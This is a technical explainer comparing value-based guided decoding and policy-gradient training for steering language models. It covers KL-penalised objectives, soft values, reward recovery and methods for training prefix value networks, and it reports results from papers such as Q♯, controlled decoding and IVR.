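# Value-Based and Policy-Gradient Methods for Steering Language Models

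## What are the two ways to steer a language model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Steering it means making it more likely to produce responses that score well on some measure, such as politeness, safety or correct answers in mathematics. The two main ways to do this are to leave the model unchanged and attach a separate network that influences which words it produces, or to train the model itself until it produces high-scoring responses unaided. An attached network usually estimates a value, which is the expected score of an unfinished text once it is complete. Developers who train the model itself usually use policy gradients, a family of methods that raise the probability of responses that earned high scores. Both approaches use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of from examples of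 the right answer.

### Tokens, policies and rewards

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 32,000 to 150,000 entries. At each step it takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far, and computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the total turns them into probabilities. The system then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.

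A language model is a policy, written π, because it gives each possible next token a probability. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prefix as the state, the next token as the action, and a complete response as one episode. Text differs from most reinforcement-learning problems because appending a given token to a given prefix can have only one result, so all the randomness lies in the choice of token.

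The reward normally comes only when the response is complete, often from a reward model, a network that scores finished responses. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes how reward models are usually trained. People compare pairs of responses, and the network is trained to give the preferred one a higher score. This training typically assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), where r is the score. Under this model, a response that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time. In mathematics and programming, a simple check of whether the answer matches the correct one or the code passes its tests can replace the reward model.

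A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy that pursues its score without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore measure the drift from the base model, π_ref, which is the language model before steering. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log [π(response) / π_ref(response)] over responses drawn from π

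The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the steered policy puts more probability on responses that were improbable under the base model. The common objective is to maximise the expected reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The weight β sets the penalty for drifting from the base model, so a small β allows strong steering.

### The value of an unfinished text

The value function, V(prefix), is the expected reward if a specified policy finishes the response. One could estimate it by brute force, having the base model complete the same prefix a hundred times and averaging the rewards. The value depends on the policy, so a half-written proof has a higher value if a stronger model will finish it. The Q-function, Q(prefix, token), is the value after adding a particular next token to the prefix.

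In most settings V and Q need separate treatment. A chess player's move leads to a new position only after the opponent has replied, so the value of the move is an average over several positions. Text has no opponent, and Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, use this to replace one function with the other:

Q(prefix, token) = V(prefix + token)

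By definition, Q is the reward for adding a token plus the average value of the states that might follow. Before the response ends, adding a token earns no reward and only one state can follow, so Q equals the value of the longer prefix. For a token that ends the response, Q and that value both equal the final reward. (Some training methods penalize drift at each token, and Q must then include that penalty.) A network for V can therefore be used in place of a network for Q. It needs only one output instead of one for every token in the vocabulary, but it must be run on each candidate continuation.

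### One prompt, two approaches

*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2023) discusses the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", where the task is to continue in a positive tone. Suppose the base model has only three candidates for the next token, and a value model, a separate network trained to estimate V or Q, has scored how likely the text is to end positively after each one. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with β set to 0.25.

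| Next token | Probability under the base model | Estimated value | Probability after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 60% | 0.2 | 22% |
| person | 10% | 0.8 | 41% |
| simple | 30% | 0.5 | 37% |

Guided decoding is the general name for generation in which an outside score reweights or selects a frozen model's choices. It can produce the last column by adding value/β to each logit and converting to probabilities as before. The value of "person" is 0.6 higher than that of "bad", which adds 2.4 to the difference between their logits and multiplies the odds of "person" over "bad" by about eleven. The expected value rises from 0.35 to 0.56. The KL divergence at this step is 0.43, which gives a penalty of 0.11 at the chosen β, less than the 0.21 gain in expected value. The system then draws a token and repeats the procedure on the longer prefix. The base model's weights, the numbers inside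 the network that determine its logits, stay the same throughout.

In policy training, the model instead writes many complete continuations of the prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring continuations more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many updates, the logit for "person" rises because continuations that contain it score well more often, even though no label marks it as a better token than "bad". Because the same weights serve every prompt, the updates can also alter responses to prompts that never appeared in training. The result is a single network whose own logits might give probabilities of 22%, 41% and 37% without a value model.

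Training does not always get that far. In the actual case that Liu and colleagues report, the trained model still ranked "bad" first and produced a negative continuation. They had trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that has its own value function, called a critic. The critic estimates how well the current policy will do from a given prefix, which lets the algorithm tell better-than-expected choices from worse ones. The critic's target changes whenever the policy does, whereas a value model for a frozen base model has a fixed target. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast between its own method and PPO. Developers usually discard the critic once training ends.

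### What the training produces, and where it acts

The labels "value-based" and "policy-based" often combine two separate distinctions. The first is whether training produces an estimate of value or a rule for choosing tokens. The second is whether the result is used in a separate component at generation time or built into the model's own weights. All four combinations exist. Zhou and colleagues combine the two distinctions when they introduce policy-based methods as those that update the weights and offer their value-based method as one that does not. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by the second distinction alone, into "generator improvement" and "inference-time add-on". Neither usage is wrong, but a reader who moves between them can easily take "value-based" to mean that the model's weights stay unchanged.

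Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al.) trains a separate value function to score prefixes and uses the scores to reweight a frozen model's next-token probabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a policy by updating the model's own weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early example of RLHF on language models.

The other two combinations are less familiar. *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (Lu, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) trains a small language model, the adapter, and multiplies its next-token probabilities by those of a frozen base model. Reinforcement learning updates only the adapter. The adapter is a policy because it outputs probabilities rather than reward estimates, but it is separate from the model it steers. In one test, an adapter the size of a distilled GPT-2 steered GPT-3, which is about a thousand times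 larger.

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM; Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse, using value learning to change the model itself, so that it needs no helper at generation time. The method treats the model's own logits as Q-values and adjusts the weights until those values, taken over a whole response, agree with the reward the response earned.

Liu and colleagues combine both ways. They train a policy with PPO, then keep the critic and use it to guide a tree search, which looks a few tokens ahead before choosing each one. With the search, "person" overtook "bad" in the example above.

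| Method | What it learns | Where that acts | What runs at generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues | Value | Separate component | Base model and value model |
| Lu and colleagues | Policy | Separate component | Base model and adapter |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Policy | Weights | Trained model |
| Yuan and colleagues | Value | Weights | Trained model |
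| Liu and colleagues | Policy and value | Weights and separate component | Trained model, critic and tree search |

Values and policies are less distinct than the table suggests. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proves that the logits of any language model are the optimal Q-values for some reward function, once the objective includes a suitable penalty for drift. The proof guarantees only that such a reward function exists, and the paper notes that the function may not be smooth or well-behaved. Whether the logits reflect the reward that a developer cares about depends on the training.

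### From classifiers and human feedback to 2026

Both lines of work go back to 2019. *Plug and Play Language Models* steered a pretrained model with a small classifier for topic or sentiment. The classifier was sometimes a single layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model. At each step, its gradients shifted the language model's internal activations towards the desired attribute. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* fitted a reward model to human choices among candidate continuations, then trained the language model to maximize the predicted reward, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model.

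Classifier-based methods soon moved closer to value functions. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a predictor on partial sequences to estimate whether the finished text would have some attribute, such as formality. They used it to adjust the base model's probabilities, which required access only to the logits. If the attribute is the reward, such a predictor is nearly a value function. By 2024, two groups, Mudgal et al. and Han et al., were deriving guided decoding directly from the KL-penalised objective.

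Policy training became standard practice. InstructGPT brought PPO to large language models in 2022. In 2023, direct preference optimisation (DPO) removed the separate reward model by training directly on preference pairs. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 showed large gains in mathematical reasoning from automatically checkable rewards. It used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic because it compares several responses to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues find that policy gradients without a critic are now the default and that value-based methods remain little explored.

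Work in 2026 continues on both steering frozen models and training model weights. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) guides a frozen model with a value function that scores only the most probable tokens. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) trains adapters that control how random a frozen model's sampling is, so the adapters are another policy in a separate component. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the decoder unchanged and calibrates how the score it receives balances reward against safety cost. In weight training, *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Li, 2026) extends TBRM, using one model as V, Q and policy at once. *Advantage Matching* (2026) optimises a policy using the relationship between the change in its probabilities and a value-based measure of how much better a choice is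 than expected. At least in weight training, researchers are now combining ideas from value-based and policy-gradient methods.

Choosing between a separate component and trained weights raises four practical questions. The first is how much reward each approach gains for a given drift from the base model, and how much computation it needs. The second is modularity, or whether a developer can combine steering components built for different aims, turn one down, or remove it. The third is what an auditor can inspect, which might be a value model's scores or the weight difference (the trained model's weights minus the base model's). The fourth is whether steering built for one model still works on its successor, since developers replace base models frequently.

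## Do both approaches aim at the same output distribution?

Both approaches can aim at the same distribution if they use the same reward, base model and β. For each prompt, exactly one distribution over responses maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Policy training can move a model towards that distribution, and guided decoding can sample from it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the two tasks this way. However, some well-known forms of guided decoding use a simpler value and produce a different distribution.

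### The best distribution for a given penalty

Let x be the prompt, y a complete response and r(x, y) its reward. Written out, the objective is a single sum over responses:

Σ_y π(y|x) × [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

The probabilities π(y|x) must add up to 1. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, impose this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier and set the derivative for each response to zero. At the maximum, r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) must then have the same value for every response. Rearranging gives

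π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result, called the tilted distribution, is the only distribution that maximizes the objective, because the objective is strictly concave.

Suppose a base model answers a mathematics question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.25, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(4), or about 55, which raises the share of correct answers to 86%. The relative probabilities of any two correct answers don't change. A very large β leaves the base model almost unchanged. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect the tilted distribution.

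Rohatgi and colleagues show that any policy π other than the tilted distribution π* falls short of the objective's maximum by exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*). Maximising the objective is therefore the same task as sampling accurately from π*, and the formula gives a common measure for comparing trained and guided models.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) analyses Soft Best-of-N, the simplest way to approximate the target distribution without training anything. This method draws N complete responses from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). It works poorly when the base model rarely produces the responses that are likely under the target. Even if steering at most doubles each token's probability, the increase for a whole response can double with every token, and the number of responses that must be drawn can grow just as fast.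 Steering token by token can avoid this growth if the decoder has the correct value for each prefix.

The formula also depends on using KL divergence to measure drift, and a different measure would generally give a different best distribution. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that recent work has challenged the choice of KL divergence.

### From whole responses to single tokens

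The probability of a next token under the tilted distribution is the sum of the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with the prefix and that token. The base model's probability for each such response is the product of three parts: the prefix, the token and the completion. The first part is the same for every candidate token and cancels, which leaves

π*(token | prefix) ∝ π_ref(token | prefix) × average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of prefix + token

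The soft value is β times the logarithm of that average, so the rule becomes

π*(token | prefix) ∝ π_ref(token | prefix) × exp(soft value(prefix + token) / β)

A decoder can follow this rule by adding the soft value divided by β to each logit. Cohen and colleagues prove that drawing one token after another in this way reproduces the tilted distribution over whole responses exactly. (They use the name "soft value" for the average itself, before the logarithm.)

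The soft value is also the highest expected reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, that any policy can achieve from that prefix onwards. It measures the outcome if the best possible steering continues to the end, whereas the expected reward under the base model measures the outcome if steering stops at the prefix and the base model completes the text alone.

Zhou and colleagues show that completions from the unsteered base model are enough to calculate this because appending a token has only one possible result. The exponential of soft value/β at one prefix is then the average of the same quantity over the next prefixes, and one can repeat this step until the response ends. If a token could lead to several states, the average over those states would be inside the exponential, and this method would fail.

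The soft value is never below the expected reward. When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, the difference is roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β. The difference is therefore larger when steering is stronger (smaller β) or when the reward is more uncertain.

### What guidance by expected reward optimises

Controlled decoding and value augmented sampling, the methods of Mudgal and colleagues and Han and colleagues, both put the base model's expected reward where the exact rule has the soft value. At each prefix, this choice maximises

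average of V(prefix + token) − V(prefix) − β × KL divergence for this token

where V is the base model's value function. The rule would be the best one if the decoder could steer the current token and no later one. In practice the decoder steers every token.

Mudgal and colleagues say that their token-level problem is more restrictive than the whole-response problem that RLHF and DPO address. Han and colleagues present the same rule as the solution to the whole-response problem, but their derivation optimises only one time step, so it doesn't account for how a token affects the gains available from later steering.

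Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. Under the base model, the right branch gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.05. The table assumes that the base model chooses each branch half the time.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value of the left branch | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Soft value of the right branch | 0.70 | 0.08 |
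| Chance of going left, guided by expected reward | 62% | 51% |
| Chance of going left, guided by soft value | 0.2% | 50% |

The penalty explains the right branch's soft value of 0.70. A policy that almost always reaches an outcome with a base probability of 0.05 has a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3, from the base model. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, which leaves 0.7 of the reward. At β = 1 the penalty would be 3, far more than the reward, so the best policy stays close to the base model and the two rules nearly agree. The soft-value rule favours the right branch once β falls below about 0.73.

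The wrong first choice lowers the reward substantially, even though both rules make the second choice correctly. At β = 0.1, guidance by expected reward gives an average reward of 0.44, or 0.32 after the penalty. Guidance by soft value gives an average of almost 1, or 0.63 after the penalty.

As β approaches zero, expected-reward guidance always goes left and earns 0.1, while soft-value guidance earns 1. Zhou and colleagues also argue that expected-reward guidance drifts further from the base model if the base model rarely goes left. Their calculation counts only the drift at the first choice. If we include the second choice, the claim holds only if the base model goes left less than one-twentieth as often as it goes right.

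Expected reward can also make a decoder steer too hard. In the earlier example with "bad", "person" and "simple", the decoder added expected values to the logits. If the reward is 1 for a positive ending and 0 otherwise, the soft values for the same invented numbers follow directly:

| Next token | Base model | Guided by expected reward | Guided by soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 60% | 22% | 36% |
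| person | 10% | 41% | 22% |
| simple | 30% | 37% | 42% |

The exact rule leaves "bad" more likely because one in five of its completions still ends positively, and later steering can favor those completions. With a pass-or-fail reward, the soft-value rule never multiplies the odds of one token over another by more than the ratio of their chances of success, which is 4 for "person" over "bad". Expected-reward guidance multiplies these odds by 11 at β = 0.25, and the factor grows without limit as β shrinks.

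Experiments by Zhou and colleagues fit this account. In their main test, on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, their soft-value method raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B to 78.4%, against 77.8% for expected-reward guidance. The KL divergences were 2.65 and 6.39, respectively. The accuracies are close, so the soft value's clearer advantage in this test is lower drift. At small β, expected-reward guidance drifted so far that it did worse than the unsteered model.

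### Recovering the reward from the model

The formula for the tilted distribution also works in reverse. Taking logarithms gives

β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x)

The last term, the soft value of the prompt, is the same for every response to that prompt. Anyone who has an optimal policy and its base model can therefore recover each response's reward up to one unknown constant per prompt. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

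The same identity holds for each token:

β log(π*(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix)) = soft value(prefix + token) − soft value(prefix)

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which is how much choosing it raises or lowers the soft value. In the example above, the soft value before the choice is 0.75. Choosing "person" raises it to 0.95, an advantage of about +0.20, and choosing "bad" lowers it to 0.62, an advantage of about −0.13. When the advantages are added up over a whole response, the intermediate soft values cancel, leaving the reward minus the soft value of the prompt. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) uses this log ratio, taken from a DPO-trained model, as its advantage function.

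The formula also shows why every language model is optimal for some reward, though not necessarily the one its developers chose. Setting r equal to β log(π/π_ref) cancels the base model's probabilities and leaves π. *Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function* (Rafailov et al.) proves this at the token level. It treats the logits, suitably scaled, as Q-values, calculates V from them, and solves for each token's reward. Under mild assumptions, each per-token reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function.

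The result holds only if the base model and β are fixed, each token changes the prefix deterministically, and no reward follows the end of the response. Recovering rewards from preferences also requires the two responses to start from the same prompt. Even then, the model's probabilities determine the advantages but not the absolute level of the value, because adding the same number to every logit at a prefix changes the Q-values and the implied per-token rewards without changing the probabilities. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) therefore proves only that an optimal policy's logits and its Q-values differ from their own averages by the same amounts.

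The papers also define Q differently. The Q-function of Rafailov and colleagues already contains β log π_ref, so exponentiating Q/β and normalising gives the policy directly. In the paper by Zhou and colleagues, the decoder must still multiply the exponentiated Q-function by the base model's probabilities. Using Rafailov's Q-function in Zhou's decoding rule would therefore include the base model's probabilities twice.

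Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the token terms carry useful information in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. They inserted a false salary and a false job level into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. Both errors stood out in the token terms, although the model had been trained only on comparisons of whole summaries. The check was qualitative and used selected examples.

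They also used the identity to show that searching for the most probable continuation under an optimal policy is equivalent to searching with the penalised reward and its value function, because the token terms add up to the reward minus a constant. In their test, keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step instead of one raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15%. They call this gain comparable to those Mudgal and colleagues obtained with a separate value function. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate.

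### Why a shared target does not make the methods equivalent

Policy gradients may start in the wrong direction. In the tree example, a policy that begins as a copy of the base model has a higher expected reward on the left branch (0.1) than on the right (0.05), so the first updates favour the left. They favour the right only after training has raised the chance of finding the reward of 1 within that branch to about 10%. A run that ends early, or draws too few samples to find that reward, can settle on the left even though its objective is highest on the right. A value model has a related difficulty, because it needs enough of the rare successes in its training data to estimate the soft value.

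A network may also be unable to represent the target. Cohen and colleagues study an extreme case in guided decoding, where each vocabulary token has one fixed number that the decoder adds to its logit at every prefix. This reproduces the tilted distribution only if the differences between the tokens' soft values are the same at every prefix. Otherwise, their bound on the lost reward grows with the mismatch and with the square root of the response length.

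Similar limits can also make policy-training methods perform differently from one another. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with RLHF, defined as fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, both reach the optimum if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the tilted distribution. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.

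With limited data, the two approaches can produce different results even when both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n. Fitting a reward model that uses this sparsity can reduce the error to about k log d / n, which is far smaller when few features matter. The task is artificial, but it shows that two methods with the same ideal solution can need very different amounts of data.

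In guided decoding, small errors in the value estimates can accumulate over a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the target is a random string of the letters *a* and *b*, and the value estimate is slightly too high after every *a*. If the overestimate is 10%, the decoder picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, it produces about 524 *a*'s instead of 500, a shift of one and a half standard deviations.

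They also prove that errors do not grow with length in this way if the estimate is the exact value function for some other reward. The log ratio between any language model and the base model always meets this condition, because every model is optimal for some reward. A separate value model fitted by regression may not meet it.

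## How is a value function for unfinished text learned?

A reward model scores a complete response, but a decoder that steers token by token needs a score after every token. A 200-token response provides one reward and 200 prefixes that need a value. Training methods differ in how they turn that reward into a target for each prefix, and in which policy generates the training text.

### Why a reward model can misjudge a prefix

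The simplest option is to skip value training and have the reward model score the prefix as if it were a finished response. Khanov and colleagues (2024) do this in ARGS, a guided-decoding method. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the resulting scores can be arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry loss compares only complete responses, so it doesn't constrain the scores of incomplete ones. In their extreme example, a reward model gives every incomplete response a score of 0 and every complete response the correct reward. This model fits the preference data perfectly, but a decoder that uses it leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged until the last token.

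Real reward models do better than this worst case. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) compared several scorers on summaries of Reddit posts, with the same search procedure. ARGS raised the average reward from 3.2 to 3.55, while two value models trained on prefixes reached 4.05 and 4.15.

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on prefixes directly. If people preferred response A to response B, the first ten tokens of A count as preferred to the first ten tokens of B, and likewise for every other length. With enough data, the score difference between two prefixes reflects how often people prefer responses that begin with the first to responses that begin with the second.

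A follow-up paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025), shows a weakness in this fix. Suppose the data contain three comparisons, in which A beats B, B beats C, and B beats D. Responses A, C and D share an opening, and B has a different one. The shared opening wins only one of the three comparisons, so it receives the lower score, even though only it leads to the best response, A. An opening's score therefore depends on which continuations happen to be in the dataset.

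### Regression on the final reward

The simplest way to train a true value function is to use the final reward as the target for every prefix. Mudgal and colleagues call their version CD-FUDGE, after the prefix classifier of Yang and Klein. The base model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training minimises

½ × Σ over prefixes of [V(prefix) − r(response)]²

The base model can complete the same prefix well or badly, so the targets for similar prefixes differ. The prediction that minimizes squared error is their average, which is the expected reward under the base model. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, gradient descent on this loss converges to a stationary point of the loss we would use if we knew the true values. The result requires responses sampled from the base model. If the text came from another source, the network would learn the average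 reward of the policy that wrote it.

These targets are noisy. If a solution goes wrong at token 150, the 149 correct prefixes before the error also get a target of zero. The network can learn that those prefixes were promising only from other responses in the training data.

### Learning from later estimates

CD-Q, the main method of Mudgal and colleagues, replaces most of these noisy targets with the network's own estimates one token later:

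target(prefix) = Σ over tokens of π_ref(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token)

A value function can be learned using a Bellman equation, which states that the value of a position equals the average value of the positions that can follow it. For unfinished text, the training target therefore comes from the network's own value estimates for the positions that follow. For a finished response, the target is the reward. The loss is the squared error between the network's prediction and the target, and each update treats the target as a fixed number.

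Because the formula averages over the base model's probabilities, the training text can come from any source, but the base model must be available during training to supply those probabilities. Early targets are only as good as the untrained network's guesses, and information about the reward must spread back gradually from the end of the response. Even so, in one test with response length as the reward, CD-Q predicted the lengths of finished responses with much less noise than CD-FUDGE.

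Value augmented sampling, the method of Han and colleagues, uses a compromise called TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference. For a prefix with d tokens still to come, and without discounting, the target is

(1 − λ) × Σ from n = 1 to d − 1 of λ^(n−1) × V(prefix n tokens later) + λ^(d−1) × r

The later prefixes come from the sampled response, so the method doesn't average over the vocabulary. At λ = 1 the target is the final reward, as in CD-FUDGE, and at λ = 0 it is the estimate for the next prefix. Han and colleagues set λ to 0.95 in most experiments and to 0.98 for a task that required calling a software tool. For a prefix 100 tokens from the end, the final reward directly makes up less than 1% of the target at λ = 0.95 and about 14% at λ = 0.98.

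In their experiments, an intermediate λ worked better than either extreme. Setting λ to 0 slightly lowered performance on a summarisation task. In a chat task, a version with λ = 1 earned less reward than the standard method at a given KL divergence.

### The average, the best case and the whole distribution

CD-FUDGE, CD-Q and value augmented sampling all estimate the average reward under the base model. The prefix that leads to the best response can have a lower average than another prefix, as in the earlier tree example. Rashid and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which the base model completes one prefix with a reward of 6 or −6, each half the time, and always completes another with a reward of 4. The second prefix has the higher average, 4 rather than 0, but the best response starts with the first.

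FaRMA scores a prefix by its best possible completion. It trains the network so that the value of a prefix equals the highest value among its one-token extensions. This resembles CD-Q's target with a maximum in place of the average. The FaRMA paper argues that a value function should not depend on the base model at all, since the base model is what developers want to improve.

That argument holds only when drift is not penalised. Under the KL-penalised objective, the right score is the soft value, which approaches the best case as β approaches zero and the average as β grows. In the example, the soft value is higher for the risky prefix only when β is below about 3. A best-case score would be higher for the risky prefix even if the reward of 6 had a one-in-a-million probability.

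Zhou and colleagues avoid choosing between these summaries during training. Their method, Q♯, learns the whole distribution of final rewards that the base model would earn from a prefix. If the reward is 0 or 1, the network only has to output the probability of success, p, and training minimises the cross-entropy:

−r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p)

For other rewards, the network outputs a probability for each of several bins that cover the reward's range. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bin containing the actual reward. The decoder calculates the soft value from this distribution. For a pass-or-fail reward, the soft value is β log(1 − p + p × exp(1/β)), where p is the predicted probability of passing. Since the distribution doesn't depend on β, one network can work for many steering strengths.

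A network could instead learn the average of exp(r/β) directly, but it would work only for the β used in training. At β = 0.1, the setting Zhou and colleagues normally use, a pass-or-fail reward would also produce training targets of 1 for a fail and about 22,000 for a pass. For pass-or-fail rewards, the average reward is the probability of success, so an accurate CD-FUDGE network provides everything needed to calculate the soft value. The average is not enough for graded rewards, because prefixes with the same average can have very different chances of an excellent result.

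### Borrowing a model that is already aligned

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) estimates values without training a value network, by using a model already aligned to the desired reward or a similar one. At each step, the method takes ten candidate tokens from the aligned model, has that model complete the response after each one, and scores the completions with the reward model. It then uses the scores to reweight the aligned model's token probabilities.

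When the aligned model was trained for a different reward, r_old, the method multiplies each completion's score by a factor proportional to exp((r − r_old)/β), where r is the new reward. This gives more weight to completions whose reward is higher under r than under r_old. In synthetic tests with altered reward models, this correction gave the highest average reward, while ignoring the mismatch gave poor results.

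The estimate is closer to what a steered policy can achieve than the base model's average is, but it isn't the soft value because it leaves out the KL penalty for the aligned model's steering in its completions. The decoder also starts from probabilities that training has already shifted towards the reward, so it can drift further from the original base model than the aligned model does. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a bound on this drift that grows with the length of the response.

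On three sets of prompts, GPT-4 rated Transfer Q*'s responses as good as or better than those of controlled decoding 65–67% of the time. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show how often Transfer Q* won outright. The comparison also used an approximation of controlled decoding without its trained scorer, because the original code was unavailable. It is therefore weak evidence on whether using an existing model works better than training a value network.

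### When steering leaves the training data

A value model can be accurate on the base model's text but unreliable on the text it helps to produce. Suppose the base model opens 1% of its replies with an apology, and guidance raises the share to 60%. Most of the decoder's choices then rely on estimates learned from 1% of the training data. Guidance also favours prefixes with overestimated values, so errors on rare text can lead the decoder to produce more of it.

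Q♯ addresses this by collecting new data with the guided policy. The first round uses only the base model. In later rounds, the guided policy writes the response up to a random point and the base model finishes it. The method records the final reward for every prefix from that point on, adds these examples to the earlier data and trains a new network from scratch. The new prefixes resemble those that occur during guided decoding, and the rewards still come from base-model completions, as the soft-value formula requires.

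Iterative Value Refinement (IVR), the method of Liu and colleagues, generates whole responses with the guided policy. It samples four responses per prompt, uses each response's final reward as the target for all of its prefixes, and repeats the process with the improved value model. This changes both the training text and what the value model learns to predict, which is now the expected reward when steering continues to the end of the response.

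In the tree from the previous section, the base model earns an average of only 0.05 on the right branch, but at β = 0.1 a guided policy that enters this branch finds the reward of 1 almost every time. In its second round, IVR would therefore raise the branch's value from 0.05 to almost 1. Q♯ would keep the success probability at 0.05 and calculate a soft value of 0.70. Both methods would then steer toward the right branch, since the left is worth only 0.1. IVR's value is higher because it doesn't subtract the penalty for steering within the branch.

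| Method | Who writes the training text | Target for a prefix | What the network estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-FUDGE | Base model | Final reward | Expected reward under the base model |
| CD-Q | Any source | Average of the next values | Expected reward under the base model |
| Value augmented sampling | Base model | Mix of later values and final reward | Expected reward under the base model |
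| Q♯ | Guided policy, then base model | Final reward | Distribution of rewards under the base model |
| IVR | Guided policy, after a first round with the base model | Final reward | Expected reward under the guided policy |

In IVR's dialogue experiments, a second round of training raised the average reward from about 2.8 to 3.1, and a third raised it only to 3.15. On summaries, iterating raised the reward only from 4.25 to 4.3. Sampling more responses per prompt also helped, but going beyond four added little. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

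Variety in the training text may matter even without further rounds. Liu and colleagues trained one value model on responses from a safety-trained Llama 3 model and another on responses from an "uncensored" version, then used each to defend both Llama models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training. The value model trained on the uncensored model's responses gave higher safety rates for both. The safety-trained model's rate was 97.5% with this value model and 96.1% with the other, while the uncensored model's rates were 86.2% and 81.0%. They suggest that the uncensored model produced more varied responses to learn from, but did not test this explanation.

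### Scoring every token at once or one at a time

Zhou and colleagues call a value network Q-type if it scores every possible next token in one pass, and V-type if it scores one candidate at a time. FaRMA uses the Q-type design. Rashid and colleagues report that it generates text in an average of 2.99 seconds on a summarisation dataset, compared with 19.4 seconds for methods that score candidates separately.

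A Q-type network can score rare tokens unreliably. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the network's final layer had 32,000 outputs, one for each token in Llama 2's vocabulary. Training rarely updated the output weights for uncommon tokens, so their scores could be almost arbitrary. A V-type network avoids this problem because all tokens share the same output weights.

Han and colleagues tested several fixes on a summarisation task. Calculating the training target from sampled tokens worked much better than averaging over the whole vocabulary, as CD-Q does, probably because the full average includes the bad estimates for rare tokens. Scoring only the most probable tokens during generation also helped, and any cutoff up to about 2,000 tokens gave similar results.

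They then split the output into a value for the prefix and an adjustment for each token, and started the adjustments at zero. A token whose adjustment had barely been trained would then get roughly the value of the prefix instead of an arbitrary score. This improved the results further. Training the two parts with separate objectives gave the best Q-type network, but it still performed worse than the V-type.

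Zhou and colleagues also found an advantage for V-type networks and reduced the computation they require. They score only the 20 most probable tokens and place all 20 after the prefix in a single input. An attention mask controls which parts of the input each token can use, and they modify it so that each candidate can use the prefix but not the other candidates. One pass then gives the same 20 scores as 20 separate passes.

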